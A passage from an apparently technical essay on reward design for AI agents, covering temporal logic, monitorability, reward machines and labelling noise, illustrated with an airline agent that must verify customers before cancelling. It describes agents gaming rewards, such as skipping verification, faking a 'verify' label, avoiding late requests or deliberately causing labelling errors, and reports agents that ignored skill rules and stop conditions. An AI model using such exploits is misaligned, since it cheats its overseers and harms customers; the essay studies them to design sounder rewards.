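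### What a monitor can settle during a run

Safety and liveness concern only whether a monitor can establish a violation early. Sometimes it can also establish success early. "Eventually cancel" is certain to hold from the moment the agent cancels, whatever happens afterwards. Peled and Havelund (2019), in *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*, therefore ask two questions about each property. Can a monitor refute it after finitely many steps in every case where it fails, in some of those cases, or in none? And can it confirm the property in every case where it holds, in some, or in none? The answers give nine combinations. Here they are with examples from the airline, for calls with no time limit:

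| | Can always confirm | Can sometimes confirm | Can never confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can always refute (safety)** | The second action is an identity check | No cancellation before an identity check | Never disclose another customer's data |
| **Can sometimes refute** | Verify before cancelling, and eventually cancel | No cancellation before an identity check, and either answer every question or at some point transfer the call | Never disclose another customer's data, and eventually cancel |
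| **Can never refute (liveness)** | Eventually cancel | Always speak English, or at some point bring in an interpreter | Answer every question eventually |

The full airline requirement is in the first column. Once the agent has verified the customer and then cancelled, the call satisfies the requirement no matter what happens next, so a monitor could give the whole reward at that moment. If the agent cancels before verifying the customer, the monitor can withhold the reward immediately. It must wait until the call ends only if the agent doesn't cancel.

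Adding "never disclose another customer's data" means success can no longer be confirmed early, because the agent could still disclose something before hanging up. Researchers disagree about whether to call such combinations monitorable. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached" as an example that is monitorable under one published definition but not under several others. The timing matters more than the label to a reward designer, who can penalise a disclosure immediately but has to wait until the call is over to reward the agent for disclosing nothing.

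"Answer every question eventually" is the hardest case for a monitor. Amjad and colleagues show that no finite prefix determines whether a requirement of this form is met. Any prefix can continue with an answer and no more questions, or with a question that the agent never answers. In LTLf, this requirement gets a verdict like every other formula, but only at the last step.

### When does a violation show at the end?

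Safety and liveness describe when a verdict becomes final. Whether a requirement needs an outcome-level or a trajectory-level reward depends on where the evidence is, which is a separate matter. Each class contains requirements of both kinds:

| | The final database is enough | The reward needs the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Never delete a customer's account | Never cancel before verifying |
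| **Liveness** | Eventually cancel the booking | Eventually tell the customer the refund terms |

The left column depends on the agent having no tool for restoring a deleted account or a cancelled booking. If it had one, the agent could delete an account and restore it before the call ended, and the final database would look untouched. The right column depends on the database storing only accounts and bookings, with no log of the call.

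A check at the end of a run can detect a safety violation if and only if the violation leaves evidence that lasts until then, that the check covers, and that no acceptable run also leaves. Otherwise, some run with the violation is indistinguishable from an acceptable one.

A safety violation is permanent by definition, but it may not be visible in the final state because the agent can reverse its effects. Suppose an agent issues a forbidden travel voucher and revokes it one step later. Revoking the voucher restores the database, but the agent has still violated the requirement "never issue a forbidden voucher".

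In LTLf, if p stays true once it becomes true, then "eventually p" holds exactly when p holds at the last step. If p stays false once it becomes false, then "always p" holds exactly when p holds at the last step. This is why the field b from the previous section works. It permanently records an unverified cancellation, so "b is always 0" and "b is 0 at the end" are the same requirement.

A log can also supply such marks, but errors in a log affect some requirements more than others. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, study monitors whose input loses events, corrupts them or delivers them in the wrong order, and mention that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. If a log swaps the identity check and the cancellation, an agent that verified first appears to have broken the rule, and one that cancelled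 first appears to have followed it. The swap doesn't affect "eventually cancel", because the log still contains a cancellation. If the log loses the cancellation, "eventually cancel" appears to have failed, and if the cancellation was unverified, the log no longer shows the violation.

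## Which kinds of behaviour need the history?

Only some violations of safety properties show in the final state, so the table below takes the common kinds of behaviour one at a time. Most of them come from the catalogue in Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett's *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999). They collected 555 requirements for protocols, control systems and other software, and 92% matched one of eight simple patterns. *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* (2024) works out which of these patterns are safety properties and which are liveness properties.

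The table gives each requirement's class for runs with no time limit. "Memory" is the number of situations a checker must tell apart while it reads a run, if it gives its verdict at the end. For "ship only after payment" there are three: neither has happened yet, the payment came first, or the shipment came first.

| Behaviour | Agent example | Formula | Class | Does a typical final state show it? | Memory |
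|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | Book a meeting room | F book | Liveness | Yes, if the booking lasts | 2 |
| Never do something that leaves a lasting trace | Never delete a customer's account | G ¬delete | Safety | Yes, if nobody can restore the account | 2 |
| Never do something that leaves no trace | Never open another customer's file | G ¬open-other | Safety | No | 2 |
| Do A only after B | Ship only after payment | ¬ship W pay | Safety | Only if the entries carry times | 3 |
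| Answer every request | Pay every invoice | G(invoice → F pay) | Liveness | Yes, if it lists unpaid invoices | 2 |
| Make at most k attempts | Submit a job at most three times | ¬F(try ∧ XF(try ∧ XF(try ∧ XF try))) | Safety | Only if something keeps count | k + 2, here 5 |
| Borrow and give back | Give up administrator rights after use | G(take → F return) | Liveness | Yes, if it lists current rights | 2 |
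| Keep a condition true | Keep backups switched on | G backup | Safety | No | 2 |
| Repeat a duty | Never go three steps in a row without checking the alarm | G ¬(¬check ∧ X(¬check ∧ X ¬check)) | Safety | No | 4 |
| Tell the truth along the way | Make only true statements to the customer | G(claim → true) | Safety | No | 2, plus the facts that the claims are about |
| Stop when told | Take no action after a stop instruction | G(stop → ¬XF act) | Safety | No | 3 |
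| Return as many as you took | Put back as many spare parts as you took out | None | Liveness | Yes, if the store counts its stock | No finite number |

### Goals and prohibitions

Final-state checks suit goals best. An agent satisfies the formula F book by booking the room at any point, even if it then releases it. People who ask for a room want to have it at the end, and a checker can verify that from the last state alone, without any memory of earlier states.

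Some violations of a prohibition show in the final state only when you compare it with the starting state. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked agents against the rules in their *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. One Microsoft skill told the agent never to overwrite an existing file called AGENTS.md, and the agent overwrote it. The folder contains an AGENTS.md whether or not the agent obeys, so a check has to compare the file with a copy from before the run. Such a copy is about the simplest possible history variable, and it is enough to check many rules about leaving things alone.

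A requirement to keep a condition true throughout a run amounts to a prohibition, since "backups stay on" means "backups are never off". But a copy of the settings from before the run doesn't help here, because an agent that switches backups off to speed up a data transfer and then switches them on again leaves the settings as it found them. The checker has to record whether backups were off at any point during the run.

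### Order and counting

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives "ship only after payment" as a typical rule for a customer-service agent. Dwyer and colleagues warn that a precedence rule doesn't match events one to one, so a single payment permits any number of later shipments. Such a rule also doesn't require the events to involve the same customer, so an agent that verifies one customer and then cancels another customer's booking satisfies ¬cancel W verify (no cancellation until a verification).

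To close this gap, a rule has to require that both steps concern the same thing. Li and colleagues give an example in which an agent turns dashcam video into masks that mark moving objects for a self-driving car. The agent first estimates how the camera itself moved, then uses that estimate to compute the masks. The rule requires the agent to validate each intermediate result before using it. In the recorded run, the estimate was never validated. The agent validated only the finished masks, which passed their format check.

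Checking a rule like this requires one bit of memory for each intermediate result, to record whether it has been validated. Ten results give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, plus one state for when the rule has already been broken.

Limiting the number of attempts requires counting them. LTL has no counter, so the formula must repeat the same pattern for each attempt and quickly becomes unreadable. In an example from Dwyer and colleagues, an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. Their formula for this rule nests "until" five deep, whereas an automaton needs only a short chain of states.

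Li and colleagues found that one of NVIDIA's skills set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to a GPU cluster. NVIDIA acknowledged this as a real cost concern. A limit on retries is a safety property, because once an agent exceeds the limit, no later action can undo the violation. Li and colleagues instead describe the gap as a missing liveness specification. "Send exactly one confirmation" combines a liveness property (send at least one) with a safety property (send at most one).

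Tracking a total takes more memory than tracking a count. Alamdari and colleagues mention a finance agent that must not process transactions beyond an account's daily limit. If the limit is $1,000 and amounts are in whole cents, the checker has to distinguish 100,001 permitted totals, plus one state for any total over the limit. A program could store the total as a single number, but the equivalent LTL formula would be tedious to write.

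### Duties that wait for a response

An agent satisfies the formula "pay every invoice" whether it pays at once or, as Alamdari and colleagues point out, months later. The formula also doesn't match each payment to one invoice, so a single payment after three invoices satisfies it, even though a database of unpaid invoices would show two still open. Checking the final state of that database is stricter here than checking the trajectory against the formula, and closer to what the owner wants.

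The same pattern holds when an agent has to give back something it borrowed. The final state shows whether the agent still holds administrator rights, but it may not show how the agent used them, so their use needs a separate rule. Checking that the agent restored a setting also requires a record of the old value.

Recurring duties are closely related to duties to respond. *Specification Checking*, a set of slides, reproduces Manna and Pnueli's classification, in which the standard form of a response property is GF p, or "infinitely often p". An agent answers every request exactly when there are infinitely many steps at which no request is open. On a finite run, GF p only requires p at the last step. This is enough for invoices, because an invoice stays open until the agent pays it. But an agent could satisfy GF p by checking an alarm only at the last step, so that duty needs the version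 with a deadline in the table, for which the checker counts the steps since the last check.

### Truthful statements and stopping

Checking an agent's statements requires knowing what was true when it made each one. Comparing the transcript with only the final database can miss false statements and flag true ones. If an agent tells a customer that it has issued a refund, and only then issues it, the statement was false when the agent made it but matches the final state. If the agent truthfully says that a seat is free and somebody else takes it a minute later, the final state contradicts a true statement.

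The labelling function needs the earlier part of the run to decide whether a statement about the past, such as "I have checked with the hotel", is true. Alamdari and colleagues define theirs on the whole history for cases in which the latest message isn't enough. This memory is in addition to the single bit that records whether the agent has ever said something false. A promise such as "I'll email you the receipt" is different because it creates a duty that the agent can still fulfil. False statements can also have legal consequences, and the same paper cites a 2024 case that held Air Canada responsible for those made by its chatbot.

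A stop rule forbids every action after the instruction to stop. The final state may show what the agent did, but usually not whether it acted before or after that instruction. Li and colleagues report a real case in which a Databricks skill required the agent to stop immediately if the Databricks command-line tool was missing or out of date. The agent's version check didn't return the required result, but the agent ran the Databricks commands anyway.

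A designer could write that rule in two ways:

- G(check-failed → ¬XF command): after a failed check, run no commands.
- ¬command W check-passed: run no commands before a successful check.

An agent that never checks the version satisfies the first formula but violates the second, so the first gives it a reason not to check. Li and colleagues use the second. The general rule "stop when told" has the same weakness as the first formula, because an agent that prevents the instruction from arriving never violates the rule. Requiring permission before every step would fix this but make the agent much less useful, which is one reason researchers also study what preferences would lead an agent to accept shutdown.

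### An agent deletes a file and restores it

An agent that tidies a shared folder deletes a report by mistake, notices, and restores an identical copy two steps later. Whether it did anything wrong depends on which rule the owner had in mind:

| Rule | Formula | Verdict | Is the final state enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is there at the end | FG exists | Met | Yes |
| Restore the report if you delete it | G(delete → F restore) | Met | Yes |
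| Never delete the report | G ¬delete | Broken | No |
| The report is available throughout | G exists | Broken | No |

Li and colleagues include a rule form for the tolerant reading, in which later events supersede earlier ones and only the final state the agent delivers counts. I think this reading is right more often than it might seem. Suppose an agent deletes the report and then tries to restore it, which works 99 times out of 100. A final-state reward already penalises the one failure, so the agent loses 1% of its expected reward. If the owner cares only about losing the report, and the reward reflects how bad that loss would be, this is the correct penalty for the risk.

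The stricter rules make sense when the gap itself does harm. A colleague may have needed the report during those two steps, or a program may have read the folder and treated the report as deleted. The folder may show no sign of either harm afterwards. The owner may also want to know about near misses before a similar mistake does harm, and a check of the final state can't detect them.

### A privacy breach that consists only of reading

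An agent helping one customer might open another customer's file. If it doesn't change the file or mention it, no check of the database can reveal the breach.

The formula is simple and takes only one bit of memory to apply, but labelling the steps is harder. Opening account 7 is part of the job when customer 7 is calling but a breach when customer 8 is. Whether a step counts as "open-other" therefore depends on who is calling, which the agent may have established much earlier in the run.

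The record also has to show which files the agent read. Li and colleagues assume that their recorder captures every tool call, but it doesn't record what happens inside a script. In one run, an agent called a script named secure_archive.py, which wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file, skipping the integrity check that the rules required before deletion. The record showed only the call to the script. A script could also read a customer's file without the record showing it, and unlike a deletion, a read wouldn't leave a file missing.

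A breach that leaves the database unchanged can still do harm, because the information is now in the agent's working context. An agent with long-term memory may carry it into later calls. Determining whether the file influenced what the agent told the first customer requires comparing several runs.

### A duty is still open when the episode ends

Suppose an invoice arrives at the last step, and the run ends before the agent can pay it. Under LTLf this is a violation, but not every system that checks agents treats it as one. Li and colleagues follow LTLf and judge open duties when the run ends. Alamdari and colleagues use a third verdict, "not violated or satisfied yet", for requirements whose truth still depends on how the run might continue. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026), a tool that checks agents' workflows against written policies, interprets "invoice → F pay" as "pay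 before the next invoice arrives".

Their definitions give different verdicts on three short runs:

| Run | Li and colleagues | Alamdari and colleagues | Xavier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice, payment, end | Met | Undecided | No violation |
| Invoice, end | Violated | Undecided | No violation |
| Invoice, invoice, payment, end | Met | Undecided | Violated |

The middle column never changes, because no finite run can show whether a rule of this form holds. That suits an auditor monitoring a business with no closing date, but it is not much use as a reward. The right-hand column would be a worse reward, because an agent that receives a single invoice and never pays it would get full reward.

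If the agent decides when the run ends, forgiving duties that are still open at the end gives it a reason to stop as soon as a difficult request comes in. The designer can instead tie the duty to the ending, as in "answer every question before you hang up". *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae* shows that such a closing event turns every pattern in the catalogue into a safety property, because any violation is complete once the event occurs. An agent that never hangs up would never break the rule, so the run also needs a time limit.

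If the customer or a time limit ends the run, a penalty for a request that came too late is unfair but fairly harmless. As long as the agent can't influence when requests arrive, every policy loses the same amount of reward on average, so the best policy stays the best. The penalty does harm when the agent can avoid seeing requests, for instance by not opening its inbox near the end. For invoices, a better solution is to keep the unpaid invoice in the database and start the next run with it.

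### Where finite memory runs out

No LTLf formula can express the rule that an agent must put back exactly as many spare parts as it took from a store, if there is no limit on the number. Every LTLf formula corresponds to a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of memory states and so can't check this rule correctly on every run.

Suppose a checker with N memory states could always tell whether an agent had returned every part it took. Consider N + 1 runs in which the agent only takes parts, taking none in the first, one in the second, and so on up to N in the last. There are more runs than memory states, so two of the runs must leave the checker in the same state. Say the agent took i parts in one of them and j in the other, with i < j. If the agent then puts back i parts in both, the checker reads the same events from the same state, so it gives both runs the same verdict. But the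 agent has returned everything in the run where it took i parts and still has j − i parts in the other, so one of the verdicts is wrong.

Any limit on the number of parts the agent can have out removes the problem. If the agent may never have more than m parts out, and never puts back more than it took, the checker needs m + 1 states for the counts and one for a broken rule. A cap of 50 steps on the run has a similar effect, because an agent that takes one part per step can't have more than 50 out. Real runs always have some cap. The problem is also specific to formulas and automata, since a script with an ordinary integer variable can check the rule easily.

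The rule may even be easy to check from the final state. If the store keeps a count of its stock, the checker only has to compare the count at the end with the count at the start. It needs no record of the run, even though no finite automaton could check the rule by following the run. How much memory a rule takes to check is therefore a separate question from whether the final state is enough to check it.

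Arithmetic creates a different difficulty for monitors that look ahead. Gianola and colleagues want a monitor to report a violation as soon as no continuation of the run can avoid it. They note that this problem is undecidable once LTLf formulas may contain even simple arithmetic, so no program can solve it for every formula, and they identify restricted classes of formulas for which it is solvable. A reward computed at the end of the run avoids this difficulty, because checking the arithmetic on a finished run is easy.

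### Are practical agent policies all safety properties?

Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies for agents in six domains, including privacy, communication and compliance. All 15 could be expressed in their policy language, which covers only safety properties. If all agent policies were safety properties, a monitor could catch every violation as it happened.

The sample doesn't support such a general claim. Five of the 15 policies have the form "a → F b", and one is a longer chain of the same kind. In ordinary LTL, a rule that every a must eventually lead to a b is a liveness property. It is a safety property here only because in this tool it means "b must come before the next a". So for at least six of the 15 policies, the result follows from how the language defines "eventually".

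Xavier and colleagues also acknowledge a selection bias, since the people who designed the language also wrote the policies and were unlikely to propose any that didn't fit. They picked the policies so that each of the language's seven forms would appear at least once. Basing several on outside standards, such as the EU's data protection law, reduces the bias a little. They leave truthfulness out of scope, and the language has no direct way to express "not before". Their policy on approving software deployments, as written, requires approval after the deployment, though a separate check of the workflow can require a human step before sensitive actions.

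Data from Dwyer and colleagues suggest how strong this kind of bias can be. After drawing up their catalogue of patterns, they and their associates wrote 139 more requirements, all of which matched a pattern in it. Of the other 416 requirements in the collection, 44 matched none.

Their collection also includes many requirements that aren't safety properties. At least 261 of the 555, or 47%, are liveness properties, even counting only requirements that apply to the whole run. The most common pattern was "Every request gets a response", with 245 requirements, while "A only after B" accounted for 26. The collection isn't a fair sample of agent policies either, because many of the requirements concern systems that engineers design to run indefinitely, and 304 came from the three authors, their collaborators and their students.

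Xavier and colleagues print five of the 15 policies as examples, and four of these depend on the order or timing of events, which a typical final state doesn't record. The four require human review after drafting an email, anonymisation of personal data within three steps of fetching it, approval of a deployment, and drafting, reviewing and sending in that order. The fifth forbids the agent to delete a database table, and a violation would usually show in the final state.

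## How does a reward machine turn a rule about the past into a reward?

A *reward machine* is a small automaton that turns a rule about the order of events into numerical rewards that an agent can learn from. It reads the events of a run one at a time, tracks which of a few situations the run is in, and gives a reward that depends on that situation and the latest event.

The idea predates the term "reward machine". Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, observed that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time. A Markov reward can do this if the state records enough of the history, but such a state is often hard to design by hand. Their method instead lets the designer attach values to formulas of a temporal logic, and an algorithm builds the larger state automatically. The formulas can refer to the past, so a robot might earn a reward if it has coffee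 now and somebody asked for coffee earlier.

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, adapted this approach to logics for finite runs and showed how to keep the added state as small as possible. In one of their examples, which has the same structure as the airline's rule, a robot may enter a restricted area only after it has permission. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, develop a proposal they first published in 2018. They point out that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent might as well see how it works.

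### A machine for the airline

What Toro Icarte and colleagues call a *simple reward machine* has four parts:

- a finite set U of ordinary states, including a starting state u₀;
- a finite set F of terminal states;
- a transition function δ_u: U × 2^P → U ∪ F, which gives the next state;
- a reward function δ_r: U × 2^P → ℝ, which gives the payment.

A *labelling function* L: S × A × S → 2^P maps each transition to the set of events that occurred in it. P is the set of events that the machine can read, and 2^P is the set of all combinations of them. The machine receives these events as input, not the database or the conversation.

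For the airline, P contains two events, "verify" and "cancel". The ordinary states are "not verified", where every call starts, and "verified". The terminal states are "done" and "violated". With a penalty c for breaking the rule, the machine is:

| Current state | No event | Verify | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not verified** | Stay, pay 0 | Go to verified, pay 0 | Go to violated, pay −c |
| **Verified** | Stay, pay 0 | Stay, pay 0 | Go to done, pay 1 |

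The definition also requires an entry for both events in the same step, but this agent makes one tool call at a time. Here are the careful call and the shortcut:

| Call | Step | Action | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | Ask for the email address | None | Not verified | 0 |
| Careful | 2 | Look up the account and find a match | Verify | Verified | 0 |
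| Careful | 3 | Cancel the booking | Cancel | Done | 1 |
| Careful | 4 | Tell the customer | None | Done | 0 |
| Shortcut | 1 | Cancel the booking | Cancel | Violated | −c |
| Shortcut | 2 | Tell the customer | None | Violated | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, the careful call has a return of 0.9², or 0.81, and the shortcut has a return of −c. Under the final-state reward, the shortcut had the higher return, 0.9 compared with 0.73.

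In both calls, the same action makes the same change to the database, from an active booking to a cancelled one. The machine gives this change a reward of 1 in one call and −c in the other, which no Markov reward on the bookings database could do. An agent that cancels first gains nothing by verifying afterwards, because the machine never leaves the "violated" state. That state serves the same purpose as the field b, which permanently marks an unverified cancellation.

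### Pairing the two states

The reward depends on history if the agent's state is only the database. It becomes Markov again if the agent's state is a pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the machine. This is the *product construction*. While u is an ordinary state, the product has the transition probabilities

p′(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

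Once u is terminal, it stays the same and the machine gives no more reward. The next machine state and the reward depend only on u and the latest transition. Every policy on the pairs has the same expected return as in the original problem. As Toro Icarte and colleagues explain, any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore run on the product, and any algorithm guaranteed to find an optimal policy in ordinary problems will also find one here.

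The product also has far fewer states than a state space that records the whole history, because the airline's machine at most quadruples the number of states. Two calls that verify the customer by different routes share a state from then on if their databases match, so the agent can use what it learned in one call in the other.

The agent needs to know u, because it couldn't tell from the bookings database alone whether it was allowed to cancel yet. A language model can usually work out u from the transcript of its call.

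Knowing the machine can also speed up learning. If the agent cancels while the machine is in "not verified" and loses c, the same table shows that cancelling in "verified" would have earned 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learner one such hypothetical experience for every machine state after each real action. They prove that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, still converges to an optimal policy with these added experiences when it stores its estimates in a table of its own.

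### From a formula to a machine

A designer can write the rule as a formula and let software build the machine. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues translate the formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it, then attach rewards to the automaton's transitions.

One way to do the first step is to ask, after each event, what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. The airline's formula is

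(¬cancel W verify) ∧ F cancel

1. Before any event, the whole formula remains. A step with no event changes nothing.
2. If "verify" comes first, the first half is settled and only F cancel remains.
3. If "cancel" comes first, the first half is false, so the whole formula is false whatever happens next.
4. If only F cancel remains and "cancel" occurs, nothing is left to satisfy and the formula is true.

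Each of the four possible remainders is a state of the machine. The whole formula is "not verified", F cancel is "verified", false is "violated" and true is "done". Only "done" is accepting, because a call that ends in any other state hasn't met the requirement.

The second step is to choose when to give the reward, which the formula doesn't determine. Brafman and colleagues attach a reward to a formula and give it at every step at which the run so far satisfies the formula. For the airline's formula, the agent would then receive 1 for the cancellation and another 1 for each further step of the call, which gives it an incentive to prolong the call. To give the reward only once, a designer can use their logic to pick out the first step at which something holds, or reward only the move into "done".

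In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though Brafman and colleagues note that it is usually manageable. Some rules are easier to draw as a machine than to write in LTLf. For example, the designer can require a fresh verification for each cancellation by returning the machine to "not verified" after every cancellation. Brafman and colleagues' version of the restricted-area rule similarly requires new permission for each entry, and they note that it can't easily be translated into LTLf. Their richer logic, LDLf, can express it because it includes regular expressions. Reward machines are also limited because their memory is finite.

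### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose the airline keeps its old reward of 1 for a correct final database and simply subtracts c whenever the machine enters "violated". As before, careful calls end with the right database with probability 0.70 and shortcuts with probability 0.95. Assume that the machine detects every violation, and that the failed shortcuts are calls in which the agent cancelled the wrong booking, so every shortcut incurs the penalty. If the agent takes the shortcut in a fraction p of its calls, its expected reward without discounting is

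0.70(1 − p) + (0.95 − c)p = 0.70 + (0.25 − c)p

This falls as p rises only if c is above 0.25. With c = 0.20, an agent that always skips verification earns 0.75, while one that never skips it earns 0.70. With c = 0.30, the agent that always skips verification earns 0.65.

But this compares only agents that decide how to behave before the call starts. Another agent might try to verify the customer and cancel anyway if the customer can't remember the email address. At that point a careful agent has nothing left to earn, while cancelling is worth 0.95 − c, if shortcuts work as well in these calls as in others. With c = 0.30, this opportunistic agent earns

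0.70 + 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.895

which beats both of the others. To remove the temptation in the middle of a call, c has to be above 0.95.

The four-state machine needs a much smaller penalty, because a violation there also forfeits the reward of 1. Once verification has failed, giving up earns 0 and cancelling earns −c, so any c above 0 is enough. With c = 0, the agent would be indifferent between giving up and cancelling. Toro Icarte and colleagues use c = 0 in an example where a robot delivers coffee and stepping on a decoration ends the run with no reward. A zero penalty works when the robot can always find a route that avoids the decorations, but the airline has customers whom no agent can verify, so it should set a positive penalty.

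Recent designs differ in how they combine penalties with other rewards. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) runs several machines in parallel and adds up their weighted rewards, so a reward from one machine can outweigh a penalty from another. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026), an agent that violates a safety rule receives a fixed reward of zero or less at every remaining step, whatever else it achieves. This removes the need to balance weights, but the agent keeps the rewards it earned before the violation. If the fixed reward is negative, the agent also has a reason to end the run quickly once it has broken a rule.

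### A wrong label produces a wrong reward

The machine reads only labels, so if a careful call and a careless one produce the same labels, no choice of machine states or penalties can separate them.

Suppose the labelling function outputs "verify" whenever the agent calls the lookup tool. An agent can then look up an invented address, ignore the error, cancel the booking and receive a reward of 1. Outputting "verify" only after a match is better, but the agent could still get a match by copying the right address from the booking record. "Cancel" must also be defined carefully, because if it covers any cancellation, an agent that verifies properly but cancels the wrong booking still receives 1.

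Whether the customer supplied the address depends on an earlier part of the conversation, but the standard labelling function takes only a single transition as input. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues let labels depend on the whole run so far. They define events in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for quantities that vary over time, such as the distance between two cars. The labels then hold some of the memory instead of the machine, and the agent may need to observe it. For events that depend on a short stretch of the past, they can add the formulas' current values to the agent's observations.

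One wrong label can also spoil the rest of a run, because each machine state depends on the one before. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a mining robot that must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. One cell contains only pyrite, but the robot's detector puts the chance of gold there at 0.6. A robot that treats anything above 0.5 as gold will dig there once and carry the pyrite to the depot.

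Keeping a probability for each machine state can also fail, though less obviously, when the detector's errors are correlated. If the robot digs in the same cell again and treats the detector's second answer as new evidence, its belief that it has gold rises from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and after a third dig to about 0.94, even though the cell contains no gold and the detector is repeating the same mistake. An airline that asked one language model three times whether a customer had been verified would have the same problem. Li and colleagues address this by estimating the machine state directly from the whole history, rather than combining separate guesses about each event.

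Rare events need very accurate detectors. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider a robot looking for coffee on a grid where 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. Its sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that it is right is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

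The Prob-IRM method learns the reward machine itself from uncertain labels. It did about as well as methods given a handwritten machine, and better than a recurrent neural network that had to learn what to remember.

These results are encouraging for agents that have to follow a reward machine under uncertainty, but they don't show what happens when the rewards themselves are wrong. Li and colleagues train on rewards computed from the true labels, and Parac and colleagues assume that a supervisor, such as a person, can tell for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded. The airline can't assume this, because an unverified cancellation looks like success at the end of the run.

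### Machines built from language and images

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) computes the rewards themselves from uncertain labels. A language model turns a task description into a list of events and a reward machine, and a model that can read images labels which events have occurred. The system keeps a probability for each machine state and uses the change in expected total reward as the reward for each step. In the airline example, if the system assigned a 65% probability to the agent having verified the customer, the reward for a cancellation would be 0.65 − 0.35c.

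Writing the machine was the easier half. In 114 of 120 attempts, the generated machine treated every possible run exactly as an expert's machine did. The other six machines were malformed, which is fairly harmless because software can detect it. But each task was described in a single clear sentence, such as an instruction to visit three coloured objects in order while avoiding triangles. An airline's policy is longer and leaves more open to interpretation.

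To test the labels separately, Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained agents with the experts' machines on twelve tasks. Their method succeeded more often on all twelve than asking the image model to judge the whole task. On the task with the triangles, the success rates were 95% and 15%. Labelling errors mattered most when a robot arm had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. The image model was least reliable at recognising when the drawer and window were closed. Agents trained on its labels succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% for agents trained on true labels. When the system treated each label as certain instead of tracking probabilities, success fell to 16%.

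Even low error rates add up over a run. A labelling function that misjudges an event at 2% of steps will make at least one error in a fifty-step run with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Parac, Ardon and colleagues randomly flipped 2% of the labels in two grid tasks that were otherwise almost solved. Success fell to 55% and 70% when labels were treated as certain, and to 79% and 85% when probabilities were used instead. Random flips are a mild test, because an agent that learns which actions cause labelling errors can produce them deliberately.

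### Removing or grading the labels

In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) use no labelling function. Each transition in their machine depends on a condition on the raw state, such as a range of coordinates, instead of a named event. They object that labelling functions require expert work for every environment and must suit many tasks while also fitting each one. In their experiments, symbolic reward machines matched ordinary reward machines and outperformed standard learning methods that used no reward machine.

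A second version of their algorithm learns the machine during training. It starts with a one-state machine and rebuilds it whenever the machine's predicted rewards differ from the real ones. This helps an agent discover a rule that the environment already rewards correctly, but the airline's difficulty is getting the reward right. Conditions on raw states also suit robots better than conversations, because a simple inequality can express "the robot is in the left office" but no one has one for "the customer has proved who she is".

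Adalat and Belardinelli keep the labels but let them take any value between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, "eventually" takes the highest value so far, and "always" takes the lowest value so far. In the extended version of their paper (2025), they apply this to a cart that balances a pole. The label "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the pole tilts to 0.209 radians (about 12 degrees). The agent can therefore learn from small improvements long before it succeeds.

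Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded and yes-or-no monitors in twelve environments. Average task completion was higher with the graded monitors in eleven, often narrowly, but by 95% to 5% on a task that involves swinging up a jointed pendulum. On Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, the yes-or-no monitor did better, by 62% to 59%. The environments' handwritten rewards still outperformed the graded monitors in nine of the twelve, in some cases using information that the agent couldn't see. Adalat and Belardinelli acknowledge that the benefit depends on how well the designer can define the grades.

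Grades suit quantities like balance, where nearly right is nearly as good, but they are risky for permissions. If a customer who gives only a name counts as 0.5 verified, then under the minimum rule the agent gets half the full reward for cancelling that customer's booking without completing the identity check.

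## What can rewards express, and what can agents learn from them?

The airline's reward machine gives reward for verifying a customer and then cancelling, which no Markov reward on the bookings database can do. But some tasks cannot be expressed even by a reward that depends on the whole run. An agent may also fail to learn a task that its reward expresses perfectly, because its experience is limited.

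### Two meanings of "express"

Under a weak definition, a reward expresses a task if the policy the designer wants receives the most reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can do this for any policy that is *deterministic* (it always takes the same action in a given state) and *stationary* (its choice depends only on the current state). One such reward is 1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy would take, and 0 otherwise.

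This doesn't help the airline if its state is only the bookings database. Looking up an account doesn't change that database, so a deterministic stationary policy that looks up the account once will keep looking it up forever and never cancel. The careful policy is stationary only if the state also records whether the agent has verified the customer.

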